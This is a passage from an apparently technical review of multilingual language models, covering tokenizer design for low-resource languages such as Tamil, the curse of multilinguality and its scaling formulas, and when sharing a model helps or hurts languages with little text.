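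In another test, Naous and Xu measured whether models favoured Arab or Western names in sentences that only an Arab name would suit. The models favoured Western names less often in English than in Arabic, although they did poorly on food and drink in both languages. So a model can represent Arab culture worse in Arabic than in English. This finding is about recognising and choosing names and doesn't show whose values a model expresses. Naous and Xu also didn't test for stereotypes or study other non-Western languages.

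A larger Arabic vocabulary lowers the token premium by keeping more words whole, but if Naous and Xu are right about single tokens, it could also make some Arab names harder for the model to recognise. This gives developers a reason to check more than token counts.

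## Does tokenizer choice matter most for languages with the least text?

Experiments that change only the tokenizer suggest that tokenizer choice matters most for languages with little training text, although Chinese is a large exception. They also suggest that a language can get too much of the vocabulary as well as too little. When Meister and colleagues gave Tamil a much larger part in building the tokenizer, Tamil text took far fewer tokens, but the model predicted it much worse.

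### Swapping the tokenizer and keeping the text

Multilingual BERT (mBERT) is an early model that fills in missing words in 104 languages. Models for a single language often beat it, and researchers usually blamed its shortage of training text in each language. In *How Good is Your Tokenizer?*, Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020) tested whether the tokenizer was also responsible. They chose Arabic, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean and Turkish, where mBERT was trained on much less text than the single-language models and also split words into more pieces. For each language, they trained two new models on the same Wikipedia text, one with mBERT's tokenizer and one with a tokenizer built for that language.

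The table gives average scores over the five languages. The last column is for existing single-language models, whose developers had used more text.

| Task | mBERT's tokenizer, Wikipedia | Own tokenizer, Wikipedia | Own tokenizer, more text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 79.4 | 81.7 | 82.3 |
| Judging sentiment | 90.6 | 91.9 | 92.6 |
| Finding names | 90.5 | 90.8 | 91.1 |
| Parsing sentences | 86.3 | 86.8 | 88.3 |
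| Labelling parts of speech | 96.1 | 96.2 | 96.2 |

Rust and colleagues concluded that the tokenizer is as important as the amount of text, which is roughly right on average. The tokenizer mattered more for question answering, while the extra text mattered more for parsing. The existing models also differed from the new ones in ways other than their text. The Indonesian one, for example, ignored capital letters.

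The researchers also gave mBERT itself new tokenizers, retraining only the numbers that represent each token. The resulting models outperformed the original mBERT in 20 of 24 combinations of language and task.

These gains probably overstate what a typical language would get, because the researchers picked languages that mBERT's tokenizer handled badly. The performance gap was usually negligible in English, Japanese and Chinese, where mBERT split words about as much as the single-language models did and had similar amounts of training text. None of the five languages is very short of text, so the experiment couldn't show whether scarcity makes the tokenizer more important.

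### Fifty-four tokenizers, 31 languages

Meister and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether tokenizer choice matters most for languages with the least text. Their main comparison uses 54 of their 123 models, each with a different tokenizer. The 54 models share a design and have about 1.27 billion parameters. Each was trained on 9.2 billion tokens, in two to three passes over the same 25 gigabytes of text. The researchers built 52 of the tokenizers and took the other two from Mistral and Meta. The tokenizers differ in how they build the vocabulary, how they split text beforehand, how they encode characters, and the text they were trained on.

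Tamil has 37 gigabytes of text in FineWeb2, but the training mix contained only 17 megabytes of it. The experiment therefore shows what happens when Tamil text is as scarce as text in a low-resource language.

The researchers measured bits per byte (BPB) on the translated sentences of FLORES+. In all 31 languages, changing the tokenizer changed BPB by more than retraining the same model from a different random start. The standard deviation of a language's BPB across the 54 tokenizers tended to be larger for languages with a smaller share of the model's training text (rank correlation −0.52). Without Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which don't put spaces between words, the correlation was −0.69.

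Chinese has the sixth-largest share of the text but the largest spread, partly because the spread is measured in bits per byte. The Chinese test sentences average 124 bytes and the Bengali ones 356, so the same difference in bits per sentence is almost three times as large per byte in Chinese. When the researchers measured bits per sentence instead, Chinese fell to third, behind Bengali and Tamil. The overall correlation hardly changed, at −0.54.

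Scarcity may not be the only cause of this pattern. Many of the languages with the smallest training shares, such as Tamil, Bengali, Hebrew, Hindi and Korean, also have their own scripts. Using a non-Latin script explains 17 percent of the variation in spread, while training share explains 8 percent. With 31 languages, Meister and colleagues could not reliably separate the effects of script and training share. Results for scarce languages also vary more from one random start to another, which would widen their spread even if every tokenizer suited them equally well.

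No tokenizer was best for every language, and 16 of the 54 came first for at least one. But largely the same tokenizers did well on the ten languages with the smallest shares. The tokenizer with the best average over all 31 languages ranked in the top 11 for each of these ten.

### Leaving a language out

A more direct test is to build a tokenizer without any text in a language and see how much worse the model gets at that language. Meister and colleagues compared four tokenizers that differed only in the languages they were trained on: English alone, the six languages with the largest shares, the top 21, and all 31. A language's penalty is its average BPB with the tokenizers that leave it out, minus its average with those that include it. All four include English, so they used a separate tokenizer for it.

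The penalty was positive for all 31 languages. The table shows the averages for the other 30.

| Languages | Tokenizers that leave them out | Average penalty (BPB) |
|---|---|---|
| Russian, Spanish, German and French | 1 | 0.018 |
| Chinese | 1 | 0.264 |
| 15 with middling shares | 2 | 0.021 |
| 10 with the smallest shares | 3 | 0.033 |

Apart from Chinese, the penalty grows as the share of text falls, but the trend is weak. Across all 31 languages, the correlation between penalty and share is −0.33, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.068). It becomes significant, at −0.36, if the shares are measured by content instead of bytes. It is also significant, at −0.63, among 15 languages that two of the tokenizers leave out. These are apparently the 15 with middling shares, so this result is weak evidence about the scarcest languages. Trying several controls also makes it more likely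 that one result will be significant by chance.

Splitting a language's text into smaller pieces doesn't explain the whole penalty. Models whose tokenizers covered fewer languages had a higher average BPB over all 31 languages, not just the ones left out. Because the token budget was fixed, a model also usually trained on less text in a language its tokenizer left out. The median reduction was 18 percent, and languages that lost more text tended to have larger penalties.

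Still, including scarce languages barely hurt results for the others. The tokenizer for all 31 languages gave a lower BPB than the six-language tokenizer in 30 of them, and the BPB for English changed by less than it does between random starts.

Meister and colleagues did not convert these differences into effective data, so it isn't clear how many megabytes of Tamil or Hindi text a penalty of 0.033 corresponds to.

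### More vocabulary, worse predictions

In tests by Meister and colleagues, languages did worse when given a larger share of the tokenizer's training text, which may be surprising if leaving a language out also hurts it.

They trained most of their tokenizers on text with about the same proportions of each language as the model's training text. They also trained versions of five tokenizers on equal amounts of text from each of the 30 languages other than English. This increased the amount of text for the 15 languages that previously had the least, but their average BPB rose in all five cases, by between 0.003 and 0.018.

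They then built a tokenizer with the shares reversed, so that Tamil, which had the lowest sampling weight in the model's training text, supplied the most text to the tokenizer. Tokens per Tamil word fell by 62 percent, but the model's BPB for Tamil rose by 0.267, about eight times the average increase from leaving one of the ten scarcest languages out of a tokenizer. BPB generally rose most for the languages with the least training text. Average BPB also rose with two other tokenizers that had the same shares assigned to languages at random, but the rise for each language had no significant link with how much text it had.

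In this experiment the models trained on the same text two to three times. Meister and colleagues repeated it with a larger collection of text in which the model never saw a document twice:

| Language | Change in BPB, repeated text | Change in BPB, no repeated text |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | +0.267 | +0.139 |
| Bengali | +0.262 | +0.100 |
| Hebrew | +0.072 | less than 0.01 either way |
| Korean | +0.047 | less than 0.01 either way |
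| Average of 31 languages | +0.026 | +0.012 |

When text wasn't repeated, about half of Tamil's rise remained, and languages with little text no longer worsened more than others. Avoiding repetition also meant training the model on more distinct Tamil sentences, so this result fits the idea that a larger vocabulary needs more text. Developers usually can't avoid repeating text for low-resource languages, so the results with repetition are probably closer to what would happen in practice.

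The model with the new tokenizer did worse even though it read slightly more Tamil than the model with the ordinary tokenizer. It saw fewer Tamil tokens, though, because each one covered more text. To test whether this mattered, Meister and colleagues added enough Tamil to bring the number of tokens back up. The new tokenizer's BPB was still 0.233 higher than the ordinary tokenizer's on the same enlarged mix.

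The 54 tokenizers in the main comparison show a similar pattern for Tamil. Those that split Tamil words into fewer pieces tended to give worse predictions, although fewer pieces usually go with better predictions.

### Does each token get enough examples?

Meister and colleagues suspect that the model had too little Tamil text to learn its new tokens. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. These numbers start random, and the model learns useful values mainly from text in which the token occurs.

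The Turkish word *evlerde* means "in the houses". If it is a single token, the model has to learn what it means from the few sentences that contain it. If the tokenizer splits it into *ev* (house), *ler* (plural) and *de* (in), the model can learn the two endings from thousands of other words.

With a larger vocabulary, each entry appears less often in the same text, on average. Suppose a tokenizer has 1,000 Tamil entries and averages ten bytes per token. Then 17 megabytes of Tamil contains an average of 1,700 examples of each entry. With 20,000 entries and 15 bytes per token, the average is fewer than 60. Most entries would have even fewer, since some words are far more common than others.

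Researchers in machine translation had already described this trade-off. *Optimizing Segmentation Granularity for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) explains that more merges give the program fewer pieces to get right in each word, but also fewer examples of each piece. In *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, Sennrich and Zhang (2019) doubted that a program could learn rare words and word parts well when they are single tokens. They trained a German–English translation program on only 5,000 sentence pairs, containing about 100,000 English words. Cutting the vocabulary from about 14,000 entries to 2,000 raised the program's score from 7.2 to 12.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100.

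That program used an older kind of network. *A Call for Prudent Choice of Subword Merge Operations* (Ding, Renduchintala and Duh, 2019) also tested Transformers, the design behind today's language models, on small collections of translations between English and Arabic, Czech, French or German. The larger of the two Transformers did best with at most 1,000 merges in every case, and scored 2.4 to 3.6 BLEU points lower with 32,000. These languages have plenty of text elsewhere, so the results show the effect of a small training set, not of anything unusual about low-resource languages.

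In *Finding the Optimal Vocabulary Size for Neural Machine Translation*, Gowda and May (2020) offer a rule of thumb for this trade-off. They recommend the vocabulary that makes sentences as short as possible while about 95 percent of its entries still appear at least 100 times in the training text. For translation between German and English, 8,000 entries or fewer worked best with up to a million sentence pairs, and a large vocabulary did best only with 4.5 million pairs. Splitting text into single characters was never the best choice.

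*Optimizing Transformer for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2020) gives some contrary evidence. Transformers were less sensitive to vocabulary size than older networks, though smaller vocabularies still worked better with less text. With extremely little text, removing the rarest tokens from the vocabulary made translations worse.

Meister and colleagues tested the rare-token explanation directly, and it accounts for only a small part of Tamil's rise. The model did predict rare tokens badly. Among Tamil tokens of 15 to 19 bytes, those with at most 100 examples required 1.13 bits per byte, compared with 0.54 for those with more than 1,000. But very rare tokens, with ten or fewer examples, made up only 2.6 percent of the Tamil test text, and predicting them perfectly would have removed at most 13.6 percent of the rise. Most of the rise came from more common tokens. Tamil tokens that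 were in both vocabularies and had about the same number of examples required 1.61 times as many bits with the new tokenizer.

This test may understate the harm from rare tokens, because it measures only how hard they are to predict. A model also uses each token to predict the ones after it, so a poorly learned token could make the common tokens that follow harder to predict.

Meister and colleagues suggest another possible cause, overfitting. Longer tokens appear in fewer different contexts, and a model trained on those contexts several times may fit them too closely to predict new sentences well. This would explain why repetition made the rise larger, but they haven't tested it separately. The new tokens may also be too long. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that predictions get worse when tokens are either longer or shorter than the optimum.

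### Too little coverage or too much vocabulary?

A language can therefore do badly if the tokenizer was trained on little or none of its text, because the text then breaks into tiny fragments. It can also do badly if the tokenizer was trained on a great deal of its text but the model was not, because the vocabulary then contains tokens that the model can't learn well. The same tokenizer can cause both problems. The upside-down tokenizer was trained on much less Chinese text and much more Tamil text than usual. Without repeated text, BPB rose by about 0.14 in both languages.

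The problem is most extreme when the model trains on no text in a language. Meister and colleagues built four tokenizers from a sample of all the languages in FineWeb2, but trained the models on only the usual 31. Average BPB in 183 other languages was between 0.20 and 0.42 higher than with comparable tokenizers built from the usual 31. A tokenizer that covers hundreds of languages may have low token premiums for many of them, but its tokens for a language are of little use to a model that hasn't learned them.

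Zhang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Neural Machine Translation to Language Imbalance*, seem to contradict this. They trained a single translation model for eight languages and varied only each language's share of the tokenizer's training text. In natural proportions, Tamil made up less than 2 percent of that text. Giving all eight languages equal shares raised Tamil's BLEU score from 3.4 to 4.0 for translation into English and from 7.6 to 8.7 for translation from English, while the average over all languages hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping languages as balanced as possible, whereas Meister and colleagues recommend starting with the proportions of the model's training text.

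Vocabulary size may explain the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues used 20,000 entries for eight languages, an average of 2,500 each, and trained on 97,000 pairs of Tamil and English sentences. If a Tamil sentence takes 25 tokens, each of 2,500 entries would have almost 1,000 examples on average, so an equal share could fix Tamil's poor coverage without adding many rare tokens. Meister and colleagues used about 128,000 entries, so a large share could give Tamil far more tokens than 17 megabytes of text could support. Nobody has tested this by changing both the vocabulary size and the shares in the same experiment.

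Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid both problems in *Allocating Large Vocabulary Capacity for Cross-lingual Language Model Pre-training* by assigning vocabulary entries to languages 1,000 at a time. Each batch goes to the language whose text representation it would improve most, with extra weight for languages with more training text. They reasoned that many languages have too few entries, but that a model can learn only so much from scarce text, so a very large allocation to a language with little text would be wasted. A model using their 500,000-entry vocabulary for 86 languages averaged 63.1 on seven benchmarks, compared with 61.4 for one using an ordinary vocabulary of the same size.

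The right share depends on the size of the vocabulary and how much text the model will train on, so these results don't give developers one share that suits every language with little text. Developers can still narrow down the candidate tokenizers with little computation. Meister and colleagues computed nine simple measures of each tokenizer in each language, such as tokens per word and bytes per token. From these alone, they could correctly predict in 89 percent of cases which of two tokenizers would give the better average BPB.

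### How far do the results carry?

Meister and colleagues' main results come from models of one size and design, with one vocabulary size and usually one training run per tokenizer. The average ranking of tokenizers hardly changed when they removed repeated text or doubled the training budget, but rankings for individual languages were less stable. The rankings with and without repeated text were nearly uncorrelated in Chinese (−0.11) and only weakly correlated in Hindi (0.23).

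Better predictions also don't guarantee better answers. Tokenizer choice made a measurable difference on a grammar test in 21 of 24 languages, but the models were too small for most of the harder tests. They scored close to chance on reading comprehension and on questions about cause and effect, so we can't tell from this experiment how much a tokenizer would change a useful assistant's answers.

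Commercial models train on thousands of times more text than this experiment used, so different languages are at risk. A developer who used all 37 gigabytes of Tamil in FineWeb2 would have about 2,000 times as much Tamil text as the experiment did, probably enough for a model to learn tens of thousands of Tamil tokens. But hundreds of other languages have only a few megabytes of text anywhere. For them, a large vocabulary allocation could still do more harm than good, however large the model's total training set.

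## How much does a model lose when it must serve more languages?

A model with a few billion parameters seems to lose little when its developers add languages, as long as the languages it already serves keep their training text. Very small models can lose a great deal. In many experiments, adding languages also reduces the training text for the existing ones, so the measured loss reflects both the reduced text and the model's limited capacity.

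### More to learn with the same parameters

Developers fix a model's number of parameters before training. Some of what the model learns, such as which city is the capital of Kenya, is useful in many languages, while some, such as Finnish case endings, is useful in only one. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) explains the curse in these terms. Languages share many parameters, but each also needs some of its own, so adding languages can use up the model's capacity, and this happens sooner in small models.

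Adding a language to a model can help the languages it already serves through transfer, but it also reduces the capacity available to each. The gain from transfer may outweigh this loss when the model serves only a few languages, but may no longer do so when it serves many.

When the total amount of training text is fixed, adding languages also leaves less text for each one. A training run of 100 billion tokens gives each language ten billion if it is split evenly among ten languages, but only one billion if it is split among 100. The model's Russian would get worse even with unlimited parameters, because it was trained on less Russian.

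### The experiment that named the curse

Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, trained models to fill in missing words in 7, 15, 30, 60 or 100 languages and tested them on XNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages raised accuracy, especially in languages with little text. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in all languages. Overall accuracy fell from 71.8 percent with 7 languages to 67.7 percent with 100. Conneau and colleagues called this the curse of multilinguality.

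They also tried larger models. The seven-language model represented each token with 768 numbers. They raised this to 960 for 30 languages and 1,152 for 100. The wider 30-language model matched the seven-language one, but the wider 100-language model still did worse. They blamed the vocabulary, which had 150,000 entries in every model and now had to cover 100 languages.

So a larger model can make up for the loss. That doesn't prove that a lack of capacity caused the loss, because a wider seven-language model would presumably have improved too. The same researchers' final model, XLM-R, had 550 million parameters, covered 100 languages and trained on far more text. In 2019, it did about as well on English tests as RoBERTa, a model trained only on English.

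### A formula for adding languages

Longpre and colleagues measured the curse with models of about 10 million to 8 billion parameters, trained on mixes of 4 to 50 languages with equal shares. They added the number of languages, K, to the Chinchilla law:

L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

The letters mean the same as before, except that L and D now refer to a single language and L∞ replaces E. With K = 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary law.

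The exponent φ was positive, at 0.11, so the loss from limited capacity grows as languages are added. The exponent ψ was −0.04, so the loss from limited text shrinks slightly, which is a sign of transfer between languages. With four times as many languages and the same amount of text in each, the loss from limited capacity grows by about 16 percent and the loss from limited text shrinks by about 5 percent.

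The formula also gives the model size and amount of text that would keep the loss the same when K grows to r × K. The capacity term stays the same if

(rK)^φ / N′^α = K^φ / N^α, so N′ / N = r^(φ/α)

By the same reasoning, the tokens per language must be multiplied by r^(ψ/β). Because there are r times as many languages, the total number of tokens is multiplied by r^(1 + ψ/β). If the original model had the best balance of size and text for its computing budget, restoring each term separately takes less computation than letting one term grow and shrinking the other to compensate.

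These are the multipliers that Longpre and colleagues calculated, with the computation they imply:

| | Twice as many languages | Four times as many languages |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.18 | 1.4 |
| Total training tokens | 1.66 | 2.74 |
| Tokens per language | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Computation | 1.96 | 3.84 |

Suppose a model has one billion parameters and trains on 20 billion tokens in each of ten languages. To serve 40 languages as well as it serves those ten, it would need 1.4 billion parameters and 548 billion tokens, or 13.7 billion per language. Each language gets 32 percent less text than before, and transfer from the other languages makes up for the loss.

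The developer could also keep the model at one billion parameters and give all 40 languages 20 billion tokens each. This would take four times the original computation, slightly more than the 3.84 times of the option that needs the least. According to the formula, the loss would barely change. The multipliers imply that α is about 0.45 and β about 0.15. In a model with the best balance of size and text, the capacity term then makes up about a quarter of the loss that training can still reduce, and the data term makes up the rest. The capacity term would rise by 16 percent and the data term would fall by 5 percent, so the two changes would nearly cancel out.

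For a well-balanced model, the formula predicts almost no curse unless the original languages get less training text. The curse should be worse for a small model trained on far more text than the best balance requires, because most of its remaining loss comes from the capacity term. Developers often train small models this way to reduce running costs.

Longpre and colleagues nevertheless found that loss rose steadily with the number of languages, because they held the total amount of text fixed in that comparison. With 25 billion tokens, each of 50 languages gets only 500 million. Increasing model size and training on more text both reduced the penalty, but increasing model size helped more.

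### Why the formula fails for scarce text

Longpre and colleagues gave every language in a mix the same share, which they considered reasonable for a model meant to serve all its languages. For simplicity, they did not account for repeated text in this formula. But their source corpus, MADLAD-400, has 2.8 trillion tokens of English and only 770 million of Swahili. If Swahili were one of the 40 languages in the example, the model would have to train on all the Swahili text about 18 times to reach 13.7 billion tokens, and the formula would count every repeat as new text.

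The 32 percent reduction therefore doesn't help with a language like Swahili, because developers don't have the remaining 68 percent of the text. They can repeat the text they have, but the formula doesn't account for repetition.

Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, fitted formulas to the losses of smaller models and used them to predict the losses of a larger model trained on 200 languages. A formula that counted every token equally had a typical error of 0.32. Giving repeated text less weight cut the error to 0.17. The largest errors were for languages whose text the model had read many times over.

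### From 25 to 400 languages

In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) found hardly any curse of multilinguality in some of their experiments. They trained models with three billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. English always made up 40 percent of the text, and between 25 and 400 other languages shared the rest.

They divided that remainder in two ways. Under the natural distribution, each language's share was proportional to the amount of text it has in FineWeb2. Under temperature sampling, it was proportional to

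(amount of text)^(1/3.3)

which favours small languages. A language with 1,000 times as much text as another then gets only about eight times as many training tokens.

The table shows the loss in English and the number of tokens, in billions, that went to the 25 largest other languages.

| Languages besides English | English loss, natural | English loss, temperature | Tokens for top 25, natural | Tokens for top 25, temperature |
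|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 | 56 | 40 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 55 | 31 |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 | 55 | 25 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 55 | 22 |

Under the natural distribution, English loss was the same with 400 other languages as with 25, and loss in the other large languages stayed stable. Under temperature sampling, loss in the other languages rose by up to about 0.1, which isn't surprising given that the top 25 had almost two thirds less text.

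To remove that effect, Foroutan and colleagues repeated the comparison but kept the amount of text in the existing languages fixed each time they added more languages, for example when going from 25 to 50. Loss was again stable under the natural distribution. Under temperature sampling it still rose, but by less, so the reduction in text for existing languages explains part of the rise. They attribute much of the rest to the poor quality of text in very small languages, which temperature sampling gives a larger share. Crowding or heavy repetition could also have contributed, and these causes can't be separated in this experiment.

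English had 40 billion tokens in every run, but its loss still rose by 0.03 under temperature sampling. Foroutan and colleagues think this is because German, French and other languages that help with English got less text. They also trained models on no English at all and found that English loss fell as the 25 largest languages got a bigger share, which supports this explanation. Some of the increase in loss that seems to come from languages competing for the model's capacity may therefore come from reduced transfer between languages.

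The models' scores on English test questions changed little as languages were added, falling from 50.1 to 49.6 percent under the natural distribution and from 43.2 to 42.1 percent under temperature sampling. Both changes are within the margin of error. Oddly, the seven-point gap between the two distributions was already there with 25 languages, when their English losses were almost identical. Loss evidently doesn't measure everything that matters for answering questions.

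### Can both results be right?

Going from 25 to 400 languages is a sixteenfold increase. Under the rule of Longpre and colleagues, that would require almost twice as many parameters and 7.5 times as much text. Foroutan and colleagues increased neither, and performance in English didn't drop under the natural distribution.

The main reason is that the two groups added very different amounts of text per language. Longpre and colleagues gave every language in a mix the same amount of text. Under the natural distribution, the 200 smallest of the 400 languages had roughly ten million tokens between them, an average of 50,000 each, which is less than half a novel. They took up almost none of the training, and the model can't have learned much of them. The stable English loss therefore doesn't show that a three-billion-parameter model can serve 400 languages well.

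The other reason is that Foroutan and colleagues kept the amount of English fixed. If the number of languages in the formula rises from 25 to 400 and the text per language stays the same, the capacity term grows by 36 percent and the data term shrinks by 11 percent. For a model with the best balance of size and text, these changes would raise the reducible loss by less than 1 percent. The formula therefore does not predict a large loss for English in this experiment. Loss rose when temperature sampling gave small languages a substantial share at the expense of large ones, which made the conditions more like those of Longpre and colleagues.

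This makes the number of languages a poor measure of how much a model has to learn. Adding 200 languages with a few web pages each changes very little, but if the training budget is fixed, adding 20 languages and giving each an equal share of the text reduces the share left for the existing languages.

### When the old languages keep their text

Dag and colleagues tested the capacity explanation more directly. They trained models on 1, 12, 50 or 200 languages and compared performance on the same 12 languages before and after the expansion to 200, keeping the number of training tokens in each language the same. Ordinary models still got worse at the 12 languages, so the curse doesn't come only from having less text in each language.

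They also trained mixture-of-experts models, which store several versions of some layers, called experts, and use only one for each token. This adds parameters while keeping the computation per token about the same. With 32 experts, the loss caused by going from 12 to 200 languages was 83 percent smaller than in an ordinary model. Since the text and the computation per token hardly differed, the improvement most likely came from the extra room to store what the model learned. These models used at most 590 million parameters for each token, a size at which one would expect the curse of multilinguality to be strong.

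An average can also hide declines in individual languages. In one typical case, Dag and colleagues found that after languages were added to a model, many of the original ones were still worse off even when the average loss had returned to its earlier level.

The curse also occurs in models without a tokenizer. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) describes models that read text as images, so their languages don't compete for vocabulary entries. The researchers started with four languages and added more, keeping the text and computation for each language fixed. Results in the original four languages fell on all five benchmarks. Adding languages that shared a script lowered results about as much as adding new scripts. A larger model did better than the original four-language model on every benchmark.

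The steepest losses come from a model with only 1.49 million parameters, which Rahbar (2026) trained in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* to turn informal spellings such as "tmrw" into standard ones. The data came from twelve collections of online text, two of which mix languages. The score is the share of possible corrections that the model makes, minus a penalty for damaging words that were already right. Across the ten collections where the model was of any use, the average score peaked at 0.316 with two languages and fell to 0.191 with twelve. The English score fell from 0.384 when the model was trained on English alone to 0.088.

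Rahbar then repeated the experiment with the total amount of text fixed. The average score fell by 52 percent from its peak, compared with 40 percent when each added language came with its own text. Rahbar concludes that the amount of data doesn't explain the decline. But with a fixed total, each of twelve languages gets about a twelfth of the text, so a shortage of data would make the fall steeper, as it was here.

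The first version of the experiment is better evidence, though it has a similar problem. Training stopped after at most 8,000 steps of 256 tokens, enough for almost 60 passes through the English collection but only about seven through all twelve collections. Rahbar acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of limited capacity from the effects of less training on each language or interference between languages.

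The model did more harm than good in Spanish and Italian, which had the fewest words to correct in their training text. Ignoring any ties, they were also the only languages that did better when trained with all eleven other languages than alone. The experiment shows that a very small model can have trouble with a dozen languages, but it gives no reason to expect a 40 percent drop in a model thousands of times larger.

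Model size also mattered in *English is Not All You Need* (2026), which studied post-training, the further training that adapts a finished model to particular tasks. When the researchers taught models to call other software, adding languages beyond four or five slightly lowered the accuracy of the smallest model, which had 0.6 billion parameters. Models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters kept their gains, and the researchers saw no such decline in mathematics at any size.

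### Is there room for 7,000 languages?

*There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure* (Bafna, Verma and colleagues, 2026) proves that a new language needs very little space of its own in the space where a model represents meaning. If each new language needed its own region, the curse might be unavoidable. The paper studies embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or sentences, and treats each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

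They required two things of a perfect multilingual space. First, concepts must have the same order of similarity in every language. If "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark" in English, then *Hund* must be closer to *Katze* than to *bellen* in German. Second, translations must be closer to each other than to any other concept, so *Hund* must be closer to "dog" than to "cat". Different words must also stay a minimum distance apart, because otherwise putting each word at the same point as its translations would meet both requirements.

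The proof builds such a space by adding a short code for the language to the numbers for each concept. All German words have the same code, so it doesn't affect which German words are closest to each other. The codes have to differ enough to tell languages apart, but not so much that translations are further apart than different concepts. The number of codes that meet both conditions grows exponentially with their length, so the length needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages.

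Bafna and colleagues calculate that 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages, roughly all those in the world. The two-billion-parameter models of Longpre and colleagues represent each token with 2,176 numbers, so adding 30 would increase that by 1.4 percent. The proof also shows that the number of extra dimensions must grow at least logarithmically with the number of languages.

This result is strong but answers a narrow question. It assumes that all languages express the same concepts, and Bafna and colleagues note that concepts found in only some languages would need more dimensions. It also counts dimensions, not parameters, and a model still needs parameters for each language's vocabulary and grammar to learn which point each word and sentence belongs to. Finally, training may not find a suitable arrangement even if one exists.

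Bafna and colleagues also trained small models on 10 to 100 languages under eight conditions. They varied whether the total amount of text grew with the number of languages, whether languages had equal or realistic shares, and whether the test covered all languages or the same ten. The representations got consistently worse with more languages in four of the eight cases. In the other four, the tested languages generally still had plenty of training text. When the total grew, shares were realistic and the test covered the same ten large languages, quality stayed roughly stable, much as it did for English in Foroutan and colleagues' experiments.

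### Models above eight billion parameters

There is little direct evidence from models as large as the main commercial ones. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* suggests that large models may show little sign of the curse, but it cites Foroutan and colleagues, whose largest model had three billion parameters and who describe their experiments as far below the scale of leading models. Longpre and colleagues tested models with up to about eight billion parameters, but eight of their eleven model sizes were below 1.5 billion. They add that among reports from commercial developers, only the one on Llama 3 discusses scaling laws for multilingual training, and only briefly, and that just 8 percent of that model's training text was in languages other than English.

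Dag and colleagues tested their formula's predictions on a larger model, which stores 21.2 billion parameters but uses only 1.15 billion for each token. They didn't compare a model trained on 200 languages with one of the same size trained on fewer, so the test doesn't measure how much a model loses from the extra languages.

In the formula of Longpre and colleagues, α is about 0.45, so a tenfold increase in parameters cuts the capacity term to roughly a third. Adding the same languages to an 80-billion-parameter model would therefore cause about a third as much capacity loss as adding them to an eight-billion-parameter one. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the models used to fit the formula and assumes that the old languages keep all their training text.

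## Does sharing a model help or hurt languages with little text?

Sharing a model usually helps a language with very little text, because the model learns things from the other languages that it couldn't learn from so little text. Languages with plenty of text have less to gain, and sharing a small model hurts them a lot. The amount of text at which sharing starts to hurt a language depends on the size of the model.

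### From gain to loss

Chang and colleagues measured the effect in 252 languages. For each language, they trained some models on its text alone and others on the same text plus text in ten other languages. These ten were either the most similar or the least similar to it among the 48 languages with the most text. The researchers judged similarity by grammar, geography and shared vocabulary. The ten languages supplied equal amounts of text, totaling 10 million, 100 million or a billion tokens.

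Each language kept its own tokenizer, and the models trained on its text the same number of times with and without other languages. So the differences can't come from worse tokenization or less training on the language itself. The table gives the results in effective data, the amount of text in that language that would produce the same quality.

| Own text (tokens) | Languages tested | Effect of adding other languages |
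|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 252 | Gain of up to 33% |
| 10 million | 167 | Loss with a billion added tokens, except in the largest models |
| 100 million | 48 | Loss with a billion added tokens at every model size |
| 1 billion | 28 | Loss of 63% to 88% with a billion added tokens |

For a language with a million tokens of its own, adding 100 million tokens from similar languages helped the largest models as much as having 33 percent more text in that language. The same amount from dissimilar languages was equivalent to 22 percent more text. Adding 100 million tokens worked best. Adding ten million made almost no difference, and adding a billion cut the gain from similar languages to 22 percent. The smallest models gained 12 percent at best.

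For a language with a billion tokens of its own text, sharing a model was as harmful as losing 63 percent of that text in the largest models and 88 percent in the smallest. Sharing went from helping to hurting at around ten million tokens. At that size, only the largest models still benefited, and they benefited less as more text in other languages was added.

Chang and colleagues also tested large languages as small ones by cutting down their text, so the 28 largest languages appear in every row. English with a million tokens, for example, counts as a low-resource language. This suggests that whether training with other languages helps depends more on the amount of text than on the kind of language.

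The large percentages overstate the damage to quality. A very small model hardly improves between 100 million and a billion tokens, so a slightly higher loss can correspond to hundreds of millions of tokens. Converting loss to tokens is also imprecise. When the researchers used this method to estimate how much text some of their own models had been trained on, their estimates were typically off by about a factor of two, though these estimates required more extrapolation than the main results. They ran most of their significance tests directly on the models' predictions, so the direction of the effects is more certain than their size.

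The study's main limitation is that its largest models had only about 45 million parameters. The larger models gained more and lost less, so Chang and colleagues attributed the losses to limited capacity. They also suggested that training on very many languages may not be the best choice for any of them, but their results don't show whether this holds for models hundreds of times larger.

### What larger models gain

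Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026), in *Mix, Don't Tune*, trained models with up to 1.43 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of Arabic, with or without added English text. Based on Chang and colleagues' results, one would expect English to hurt performance with that much Arabic, especially since the two languages differ in script and family. The table shows how many times as much Arabic an Arabic-only model would need to match the mixed one.

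| Parameters | To match its loss in Arabic | To match its score on an Arabic test |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | No gain from English | No gain from English |
| 380 million | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 600 million | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 1.43 billion | 3.2 | 8.1 |

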